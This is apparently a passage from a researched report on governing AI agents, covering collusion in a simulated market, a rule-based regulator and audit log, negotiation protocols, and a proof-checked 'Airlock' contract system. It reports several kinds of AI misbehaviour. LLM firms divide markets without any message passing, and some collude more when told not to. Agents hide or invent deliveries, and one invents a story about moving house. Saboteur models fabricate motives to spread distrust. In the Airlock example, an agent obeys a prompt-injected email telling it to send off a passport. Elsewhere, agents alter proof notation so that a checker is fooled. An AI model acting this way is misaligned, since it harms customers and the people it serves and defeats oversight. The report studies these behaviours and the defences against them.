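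Now suppose A makes only flour and B only sugar. Each earns the most, $1,800, by making 60 units and selling them for $70 each. The firms have divided the market at their customers' expense.

A could earn another $200 by also making 20 units of sugar, but this would cost B $600. If B retaliated by making flour again and both firms went back to competing, A would earn $356 less in every later round than under the division. A firm that cares about future earnings therefore does better not to make sugar. The firms don't need to exchange messages to maintain the division, because each can see what happened in earlier rounds.

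Lin and colleagues found that language models can reach this outcome when told only to maximise long-run profit. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the two firms divided the market completely, and neither returned to a market it had left. Customers' gains from trade were 27% lower than under competition.

### A written prohibition and a governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the game under three regimes. One had no rule against collusion. Another added a written notice to each firm's prompt that banned coordinating output, restricting it to raise prices, and "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors". The notice also said that regulators might monitor the firms, but firms that ignored it faced no consequences.

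The last regime used a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them.

| State | What happens to the firm | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing | Already in good standing |
| Warning | It receives a public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | It loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200 | A clean record, or a credit for good conduct |
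| Suspended | It can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | It has used a credit and is briefly on probation | The firm returns to Active |

After each round, a program called the Oracle checks the public record of quantities, prices and market shares for signs that firms are changing output sharply in the same direction, that their quantities have stayed unusually close for several rounds, that one firm dominates a product, or that a firm is concentrating on one product, as A would be if it made only flour. The Oracle uses fixed thresholds and no language model. When the figures cross a threshold, it opens a case and attaches the evidence.

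The published rules determine which move fits the case, and a second program, the Controller, carries it out. The Controller can make only moves that the graph lists, so it can't invent a penalty. A's first case leads to a warning. A's next prompt includes a notice that A is under review, the round the review lasts until, and how to recover. B's prompt also includes A's status.

If A still makes only flour, the Controller starts to fine it and can raise the rate. It can suspend A only after a longer run of apparent coordination. After two clean rounds, A earns a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one step. A can hold up to three credits, which expire over time. It gets no relief while one firm still dominates a product.

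A log records every case, its evidence and the resulting move, and nobody can edit earlier entries. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the rules in force. A fined firm can therefore check that its penalty followed from the published rules, though this doesn't show the rules were sensible. Apart from suspensions, the regulator never blocks or changes a firm's output, so it relies almost entirely on deterrence.

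### Results

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium. Firm A already puts 64% of its output into flour at that equilibrium, because flour is cheaper for it to make. If the two firms mirror each other, the tiers for the costs above are as follows.

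| Tier | Share of output in the firm's cheaper product |
|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | Up to 64% |
| 1, mild | 64% to 67% |
| 2, moderate | 67% to 74% |
| 3, strong | 74% to 84% |
| 4, severe | Above 84% |

The experiment used three models from 2025. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which made six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. The table gives the average tier.

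| Pairing | No rule | Written prohibition | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

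The regulator reduced collusion in all six pairings. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% (five of 90). With the written prohibition, it occurred in 44% of runs, and the prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion overall. GPT-5 Mini colluded more when its prompt prohibited collusion.

Prohibitions sometimes work, however. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that set prices instead of quantities. Two GPT-5 Mini agents charged 57% above the competitive price, but 29% below it when their prompts told them to avoid collusion. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add such a prompt and that a regulator may be unable to verify it.

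The regulator's notices also gave advice every round, including to "diversify across commodities", so the fines may not explain the whole effect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides better evidence that penalties work by themselves. Two agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices, which Garra scored on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With a prompt that stressed profitability, the prices averaged 0.57. A warning that regulators were monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. A penalty that the agents saw only as lower profits reduced it to 0.08. Garra ran each combination of prompt and treatment only seven times, but advice can't explain the penalty's effect, because the agents received none about it.

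Mixing models from different developers made little difference to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' results. Keppo and colleagues found that other differences between agents matter more. Two patient agents running a DeepSeek model raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was still 21% when a large model was paired with a smaller one, but it fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit and to 7% when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat firms' use of different AI suppliers as evidence that they are competing.

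### What the collusion score misses

The tiers measure how firms split the market, not what customers pay. These are four things the two firms could do in the flour and sugar example.

| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 (competition) | $63 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (complete division) | $70 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | $70 | $1,500 | 0 |
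| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |

If both firms make 30 units of each product, customers pay the monopoly price, but the score shows no evidence of collusion. The Oracle might still notice, since the firms' quantities would be unusually close. If the firms divide the market, each making 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, the score is the worst possible, although customers pay less than under competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that the firms in Lin's study often settled near those quantities. The fall in severe collusion therefore shows that the regulator broke up market division, but not how much customers gained.

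The same problem can produce false accusations. If it cost B $80 to make a unit of flour, B would lose money even at the monopoly price of $70. B would leave flour to A without any collusion, and the market would look divided. To tell this apart from collusion, the regulator has to know the firms' costs. The researchers had set the costs themselves, but a real regulator would depend on disclosure by firms that have a reason to misreport.

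Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to limit false accusations, accepting that the Oracle would miss some early collusion. The regulator still issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the apparent coordination hadn't lasted long enough. At least 34 of the 43 runs that ended with only mild collusion included a warning or penalty, but the counts don't show whether a given penalty limited collusion or hit firms that were already competing.

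The fines look large enough to deter firms from dividing the market in the example. A firm earns $356 more per round by dividing the market than by competing, while the lowest fine would take $630 of its $1,800 profit. Under the deterrence condition, the regulator has to catch 57% of offending rounds at the lowest rate and only 20% at the highest. This should be feasible because the regulator checks public figures every round.

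However, the condition assumes that the regulator never fines honest firms. If, at the lowest rate, it fines firms that divide the market 90% of the time but also wrongly fines competing firms more than about 42% of the time, dividing the market becomes the better choice again. A 100% fine also leaves a firm with nothing that round whatever it produces, so its only reason to compete is the chance of later relief. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid over $3,000 in penalties by round 25 and faced the 100% rate, but had no clean rounds to its credit.

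Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their two-firm market leaves out a lot, including contracts, private information and new competitors. They also expect that firms could learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and they want tests with more firms and with firms that can communicate. They chose the penalties after trial runs in the same game, then fixed the rules and collected new results. This was the right procedure, but the same settings may work less well in a different market.

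### Whether firms would join

The simulated firms could not refuse the regulator. In the example, two firms that had divided the market would each give up $356 a round by accepting an effective regulator. In the experiment, the firms' combined profits were 16% lower with the regulator than without it, partly because of the fines. Given a choice, even a firm that wanted to compete honestly might refuse regulation if it feared wrongful fines.

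The case for joining is stronger when rule-breakers hurt the other members. In Ng and Shen's simulated market, where traders could cheat each other, honest agents earned about 7% more under a version of the governance graph than with communication alone, although this regulator was also compulsory.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models choose whether to join an institution that could punish them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some into its group's common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the group shared it equally. If all seven were in one group, each contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to its contributor but gave the group a net gain of 0.6 tokens.

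Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend one token to take three from another member, or to give another member one.

| Players | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | 93% by the end | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
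| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 28% | 5.4 |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 48% | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, medium setting (reasoning model) | 100% | 11.1 |

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through problems before answering, often stayed out. An o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could punish it. But o3-mini at its medium setting always joined and still contributed only about half its tokens, so joining didn't guarantee full cooperation. The language models also preferred rewards to punishments, unlike people, who punished more often.

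Leaving punishment to the members may also be unwise because they may punish the wrong agents. In a similar game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models'. The models often punished the most generous contributor, even in the first round, a mistake that a regulator with fixed rules at least avoids.

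The models in the joining experiment are now old, and newer ones haven't become reliably cooperative. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), recent models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about five times as much with generous partners as with exploitative ones, and they cooperated more with partners who had good reputations. A voluntary regulator might therefore attract members if other agents refused to deal with firms that stayed out, but two firms that profit from colluding have no reason to refuse to deal with each other.

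### What counts as an agreement

If colluding firms won't volunteer, the law has to bind them. American law has a gap because its main ban on collusion applies to agreements. The federal Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. The owners of A and B would break the law by agreeing to split flour and sugar between them. But if each owner told a model to maximise profit and the models divided the market by watching each other's output, a prosecutor would have trouble finding an agreement.

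California's AB 325, which applies from 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm". Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* quotes the definition as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. A language model might well meet this definition if two firms used it and gave it each other's past prices. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or similar arrangement, or when somebody coerces another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Lawyers whose analysis PYMNTS summarises therefore think the law may add little to existing enforcement.

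AB 325 makes it easier to start a lawsuit. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the complaint must show that an agreement is plausible but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. A plaintiff could then seek the firms' prompts and the models' written reasoning as evidence, but would still have to prove an agreement or coercion to win.

Other measures target shared private data. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025, the two sides agreed to a proposed settlement that would restrict how RealPage uses landlords' nonpublic data to train and run its software (Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*). RealPage didn't admit liability, and the landlord LivCor reached a similar settlement that December, according to LexBlog's *2025 antitrust round up* (2026). New York went further and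 banned algorithmic pricing in the rental market. RealPage asked a court to block that law, and the request was still pending in January 2026 (Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2026).

Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that restricting private data could help where rivals can't otherwise see each other's prices. But this restriction wouldn't have affected the simulated firms, which divided the market using only public figures.

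The governance graph penalises the pattern of output whatever caused it, which avoids the question of whether the firms agreed. To use it on a real market, a legislature would have to prohibit that pattern, or a marketplace host would have to write the penalties into its contract with sellers. Either would also need an appeal process for a firm that makes only flour because it is bad at making sugar.

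## Agents that negotiate with each other

The two firms in the simulated market divided it without exchanging a message. Agents can also bargain openly, for instance over which firm's van delivers which parcels. Because both sides accept the terms, negotiation can produce shared rules without an enforcer, but only if the agents keep their word. Those rules protect only the people the agents represent.

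### Protocol and strategy

The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin worked out much of the theory in the early 1990s and published it in a 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*. They imagined rival companies agreeing on how their agents would negotiate before each built its own.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, distinguish the protocol from the strategy. The protocol sets the rules for who may propose and when, what counts as an offer, and when talks end. Strategy is how an agent chooses its offers within those rules.

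The companies can't dictate each other's strategies, so they want a protocol with a recommended strategy that no company would gain by abandoning. Shoham and Tennenholtz, by contrast, assumed that robots would obey social laws whether or not obeying benefited them.

### One round of bargaining

In the monotonic concession protocol, two agents make offers simultaneously in each round. After the first round, an agent must either repeat its last offer or make one that the other agent likes better. They reach a deal when either agent values the other's offer at least as much as its own. If neither concedes in a round, talks fail and both gain nothing. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, notes that the talks always end if the number of possible deals is finite.

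The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested that the agent less willing to risk a breakdown should. He measured this willingness as the share of its own offer's value that an agent would lose by accepting the other offer. Suppose the first offers are worth the following.

| | Gain to agent 1 | Gain to agent 2 | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
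| Agent 1's offer | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Agent 2's offer | 4 | 8 | 32 |

Agent 1's willingness is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6 and agent 2's is (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25, so agent 2 concedes.

John Harsanyi later gave a reason for this rule. If agent 1 accepts agent 2's offer, it gets 4 for certain. If it holds out, it gets 10 if agent 2 gives way and nothing if agent 2 holds out too. Holding out therefore has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 0.6. For agent 2, the limit is only 0.25.

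Zeuthen's strategy also requires agent 2 to concede enough that agent 1 must concede next. An offer worth 9 to agent 1 and 7 to agent 2 is enough. It lowers agent 1's willingness to 0.1 and agent 2's to about 0.14, so agent 1 must concede, and it can settle by proposing the same deal. The agent whose offer has the lower product of the two agents' values always concedes, which leads them to the deal with the highest product, here 63 unless a better deal exists.

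The strategy can fail at the last step. If both agents are equally willing to risk a breakdown, both should concede, but each may do better by waiting for the other to concede. If both wait, they lose the deal. Endriss describes a simpler protocol that avoids this, in which each agent makes one offer and the protocol picks the offer with the higher product.

With three or more agents, what counts as a concession isn't obvious, and Endriss considers seven definitions. If a concession only has to improve on an agent's last offer for at least one other agent, the agent can alternate forever between a deal that one rival prefers and a deal that another prefers.

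These calculations also depend on what the agents disclose. If agent 2 convinced everyone that it valued agent 1's offer at only 2, its willingness would rise to 0.75 and agent 1 would have to concede.

### Hidden and invented deliveries

Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied such lies with postmen who can swap letters before setting out. Firms with delivery vans can lie in the same way. Suppose firms A and B share a depot on an 8 km ring road. A has one customer 1 km clockwise from the depot and another 3 km anticlockwise, and B has one customer directly opposite the depot. Alone, each van would drive 8 km. But one van can serve all three customers in a single lap, so the firms toss a coin to decide whose van goes, and each drives 4 km on average.

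Suppose A hides its nearby customer. It appears to need only 6 km for its own work, so nobody can expect it to drive a full lap for both firms. The only deal that saves driving gives both declared parcels to B, which would have driven 8 km anyway. A then serves its hidden customer in 2 km, half the distance it would have expected to drive if honest.

A different protocol removes the gain. The firms put all the declared parcels in one load and hold a weighted lottery to decide who delivers it, with odds that maximise the product of their expected savings. If A hides the customer and has a chance *p* of getting the load, it appears to save 6 − 8*p* km, while B saves 8*p* km. The two savings always add to 6, so their product is largest when they are equal, at *p* = 3/8. A has a 3/8 chance of driving the lap, passing its hidden customer on the way, and a 5/8 chance of driving 2 km to serve that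 customer separately. It expects to drive 4.25 km, slightly more than the 4 km it would expect if it told the truth.

An agent can also invent work. Suppose both firms have parcels for the same two customers on a straight road, one 3 km west of the depot and one 1 km east. They should send one van each way and toss a coin for the shorter trip, so each expects to drive 4 km. If A invents a parcel 4 km east, the eastern trip appears to be 8 km, which is as far as B would drive to serve both customers alone. B therefore goes west, and A drives only the 2 km round trip to the real eastern customer.

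Under the lottery, inventing the parcel would raise A's chance of getting the whole load from 1/2 to 5/7 and its expected distance from 4 km to 5.7 km. If B got the load, B would ask for a parcel that doesn't exist.

A cleverer liar invents a job it can produce on demand, such as a leaflet for some household, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a decoy. They prove that no agent gains by lying under the lottery if an extra job never adds more work to a list of jobs than to a shorter list contained in it. Database queries meet this condition. Deliveries on a general road network don't, because a stop may be on the way for one route and a detour for a longer one, so agents can still gain from decoys there. As with the intersection auction, a protocol that makes honesty the best choice in one setting may fail to do so in another.

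### Keeping an agreement

An agreement also does little good if the agents don't carry it out. On the ring road, the firm that loses the lottery has to drive 8 km, but it might shorten the trip by leaving the other firm's parcels at the depot. Zlotkin and Rosenschein rule this out by assuming that someone outside the negotiation can enforce a deal once it is public.

Current messaging standards don't enforce shared safety constraints. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the protocol's first stable version was completed in March 2026 and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. More than 150 organisations supported the protocol within a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

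The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools, which suits competing firms. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents can then send it messages, check the progress of tasks and cancel them.

This specifies how A's agent asks B's agent to deliver a parcel by noon and how it tracks the job. It doesn't specify what price is reasonable, or what happens if B's agent reports the task as completed when no van has left. A would need a court, a payment held back until delivery, or software that enforces the contract.

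### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* compares several ways to make cooperation worthwhile for language models. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, played four games with instructions to maximise their own points. In each game, an agent gains by not cooperating. One game was a prisoner's dilemma that used the delivery firms' payoffs from the start of this report, with 1 subtracted from each.

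The simplest arrangement is repetition, where the same agents meet again and remember what happened. The second is reputation, where agents change partners every round but see each new partner's record. The other two, contracts and mediators, change the game itself.

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose the delivery firms agree that if one speeds while the other drives carefully, the speeder must pay the careful firm 2. Each firm then earns more by driving carefully, whatever the other does. If the other firm drives carefully, a firm earns 3 by doing the same and 4 − 2 = 2 by speeding. If the other firm speeds, it earns 1 + 2 = 3 by driving carefully and 2 by speeding.

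A mediator could promise to drive both firms' vans carefully if both delegate to it, and to speed in the delegating firm's van if only one does. A firm that stayed out could then not exploit a careful rival, so neither firm would ever do worse by delegating than by staying out.

The table gives the models' average payoffs, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

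| Arrangement | Whose consent it needed | Average payoff | Payoff after users switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody's | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | Nobody's | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | Nobody's | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | Agents voted on a design, then each chose whether to delegate | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Agents voted on a proposal, then every player had to accept it | 0.80 | 1.00 |

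Every agent proposed its own contract or mediator before the vote, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Mediators scored lower than contracts at first, mainly because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often did not delegate to them. Once users could switch models, fewer of them used those two, so mediators and contracts ended up scoring about the same.

Reputation was less effective when agents could also see the records of their partners' past partners. The models seem to have had trouble using this extra information, which in theory should help because it shows whether an agent defected against a cheat or an honest partner.

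The models also gained unequally from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have if every model had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, though this mostly disappeared as the models that exploited it lost users.

These results support contracts and mediators for agents that are willing to use them. They offer less support for using them with unwilling agents, because rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. Every payment in the experiment was also automatic, whereas a real delivery firm would first have to prove that its rival was speeding.

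Contracts did much worse in Ng and Shen's simulated market, where agents had to agree on each trade separately. Each agent produced one good and needed two others, and the number of cheats eventually rose to 16. These are the honest agents' average total earnings over 200 rounds.

| Arrangement | Whose consent it needed | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Agents voted on its rules, then each side chose whether to delegate each trade | 1,556 |
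| Communication only | Both sides of a trade | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Both sides had to sign | 1,130 |
| Court | The accused didn't have to consent | 852 |
| Sanctions by other agents | The target didn't have to consent | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for contracts to the extra steps and the deterrent effect of penalties. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of twice the value of a traded unit. Negotiation took much less effort in *CoopEval* because each game needed only one contract.

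The court and the sanctions could penalize an agent without its consent, but agents had little reason to use them, because a complaint cost the victim 1 unit and risked a fine of 2 if it failed, while all the other traders shared the benefit of punishing a cheat. The mediator was free, and agents used it for 58% of trades. None of the remaining trades ended in cheating.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models that they told to sabotage the market. The most damaging version cited real trades but made up motives for them, which the victim couldn't check. For instance, it told a trader that its partner was saving better deals for someone else. Honest agents earned 13% less than they had with the simple cheats, but the market didn't collapse. The mediator could guarantee a trade that both sides wanted, but it couldn't remove the distrust that stopped them from trading.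 The 13% figure means little, since each version ran only once and the mildest saboteurs appeared to raise earnings by 14%.

### Unequal negotiators

Even when both sides honour a deal, the side with the better agent may get more from it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained for them in a chat channel, with no fixed negotiation protocol. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

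The employees had volunteered, but none of them approved individual deals. Anthropic says people shouldn't deploy agents this way outside an experiment. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another employee's agent made up a story about moving into a new home, although nobody had given it a reason to lie.

The company ran the market four times and used one run for the actual exchange. In two of the others, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so this advantage is substantial. In one case, a seller's agent sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

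People didn't notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices.

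The participants were a small group of colleagues who had promised to hand over the goods, so the experiment offers little evidence about whether strangers would keep their bargains. But it does show a weakness of relying on consent, because customers who can't tell that their agent has done badly have no reason to object or to pay for a better one.

An agent may also accept a poor offer because of how the market presents it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market where agents for customers deal with agents for businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Frontier models came close to the best possible result for customers only when search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew.

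If customers' agents favour the first offer they see, a restaurant could exploit this by sending a mediocre offer instantly while its rivals were still working out better ones. It wouldn't need to lie or break any agreement. The host could reduce the advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them in random order. Agents might still favour the first offer, but a restaurant couldn't get that position by responding fastest.

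### Harm to people outside the bargain

A bargain can be honest, fair to both sides and fully kept, and still harm people outside it. Suppose that in the deal worth 9 and 7, both firms' vans cut through a residential street at night, which costs the residents 20. Another deal, worth 6 to each firm, keeps the vans on the main road and harms nobody. Counting everyone, the first deal loses 4 and the second gains 12. But the protocol favours the first because it multiplies only the two firms' gains, giving 63 for the first deal and 36 for the second, and leaves out the residents' losses.

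The flour and sugar firms could use the same protocol to divide their market completely, since no other deal would give them a higher product of gains. A contract or mediator would then help them keep to the deal, so better enforcement between the parties makes a harmful bargain last longer. *CoopEval* warns in its impact statement that cooperation between agents can take the form of collusion.

The residents could send their own agent, but somebody would have to find everyone affected and pay for the agent. If every party had a veto, one household could block a deal over a trivial inconvenience. It would usually be simpler for a city to ban heavy traffic on the street at night, which would rule out the dangerous deal before the talks began. The firms have no reason to write that ban into their own protocol and could agree to ignore it, so the city would still have to check where the vans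 went.

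## Checking each action against a contract or permission

Firms that have agreed on terms still need a way to make their agents follow them. One option is to check each action before it takes effect, as a broker's software checks each share order. A program can easily apply a broker's limits on price and size, but contract terms are often harder to turn into such limits. Ciliberto and colleagues propose requiring the agent itself to prove that each action complies with the contract.

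### A trip under contract

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides sign a contract with these terms.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Travel budget | At most €2,000 in commitments, including fees |
| Passport | May go only to the consulate |
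| Hotels | Must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Agency's payment | A separate €300, due when hotels have confirmed all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa |
| Refund | The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that also holds the passport and the €300. The agent can affect the outside world only by calling the tools in the contract, such as one that books a hotel. With each call, it must submit a proof, written in a formal language, that the call will comply with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it returns an error message.

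Suppose the agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for €260. It must prove that Belvedere has a recorded rating of at least 7. Belvedere has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the booking. The agent then requests a rating, which comes from an AI model and a prompt that both sides chose when they signed. Belvedere gets a 5, which is too low. Asking again returns the same 5, because the Airlock reuses the recorded answer.

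The agent turns to Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and asks to book the first night for €900. It has spent nothing so far, so the proof only has to show that 900 is less than 2,000, that 8 is more than 7, and that a booking doesn't send the passport anywhere. The Airlock accepts the proof and books the room.

Later the agent downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. This is prompt injection, the attack that Amazon cites in its case against Perplexity. The agent follows the instruction and tries to send the passport, but the Airlock blocks it because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock can do this without detecting that the email is an attack or determining why the agent wanted to book Belvedere. The agent also can't copy the passport into another message, because it never receives the file's contents.

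Payment works the same way. If the agent asks for the €300 while the visa is still pending, the Airlock refuses because the agent can't prove that the job is complete. Once the hotels have confirmed all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove completion. The Airlock then pays the agency without either side's approval, so the family can't withhold payment for finished work.

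Both sides have to trust the Airlock's software, but a third party can host it. The host's hardware can show both sides which software is running.

### Why the agent writes the proof

Checking a formal proof is routine, even if finding it took a long search. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can check it with one multiplication. Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a small program can check it.

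The Airlock can therefore let untrusted software search for proofs. The agent can write its own proofs or get them from another AI model, and an invalid proof will be rejected even if the model that wrote it is faulty or dishonest. Ciliberto and colleagues think the approach has become practical because AI models can now write formal proofs on a large scale.

The Airlock has to write the statement that the agent must prove. If the agent wrote it, the agent could prove something trivial and use the proof to get permission for something else. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a similar trick, in which AI agents using a system for submitting proofs changed the notation so that a valid proof no longer established what it was supposed to.

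Prices and messages can also change while the agent is looking for a proof. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock keeps updating its record of the situation, and each proof must remain valid for a stated number of these updates. If the agent takes longer than that, the Airlock rejects the proof. A difficult proof can make the agent miss its chance to act, but it doesn't put the family at risk.

### The guarantee

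Let *s* be the state, which means the recorded facts that matter to the contract, such as how much the agent has committed and who has received the passport. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the state complies with the contract. For the trip, *C*(*s*) is true when

- spending ≤ €2,000
- recipients of the passport ⊆ {consulate}
- rating(*h*) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel *h*

Each tool comes with a model of every state that could arise while it runs, including changes that the tool doesn't cause. Let *D*(*s*, *s′*) mean that a call starting in state *s* could lead to state *s′*. Before the call, the agent has to prove that

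for every *s′*, if *D*(*s*, *s′*) then *C*(*s′*)

The agent must also prove that the model includes at least one possible *s′*. Without this condition, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically. Because the agent can't see the whole state, its proof must hold for every compliant state that fits what it can see.

The main result is that the contract holds at every moment, whatever the agent does:

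*C*(*s*(*t*)) for every time *t* from the start of the contract until it closes

The argument works forward through time, like the one for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety on the road. The Airlock starts the contract only in a compliant state. A call that begins in a compliant state stays within compliant states, because the agent has proved that it will. The Airlock's own work between calls also stays within compliant states, so the next call begins in one too. Unlike the argument for cars, this one assumes nothing about the agent's behaviour, so it covers a malicious agent as well as one hijacked by an email. Ciliberto and colleagues have also published a version of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them.

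### What the guarantee assumes

The result so far concerns the Airlock's records. It protects the family's money and passport only under further assumptions, starting with isolation. If the agency's agent also had the family's credit card number, it could pay Belvedere without submitting a proof.

The tool models must also be accurate. If the payment company lets merchants charge 5% more than the authorised amount, the Airlock has to count the Aurora booking as €945. It also has to record that amount before it sends the payment instruction, because the hotel could charge the card before any receipt comes back. A genuine booking confirmation shows that the hotel promised a room, but the hotel could still cancel. The system therefore depends on the compliance and honest disclosure of hotels and payment companies, though not on the agent's compliance.

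The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, and the Airlock must carry out exactly the call that it checked. These assumptions are the easiest to test, because the checker is small and the parties can inspect the Airlock's software. The parties can also require several independent checkers to agree, so that one reliable checker is enough to block an invalid proof.

It is much harder to ensure that the contract expresses what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Under such a contract, every action could pass the checks and still leave the family with a useless trip. The family's own contract has a gap too, because it lets the agency choose the hotels that pay it the most commission, as long as they have a rating of at least 7, and spend the whole €2,000 on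 them. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from the model that rates it.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI models could help write contracts and search for outcomes that comply with them but that nobody wants. The family could then look at a few absurd trips before signing. This seems useful, though they haven't tested it, and people may not notice what is missing from the examples they see. They also want the parties to record who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails. This record would resemble the safety case that the UN rules require for a driverless car.

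### Other agents and outsiders

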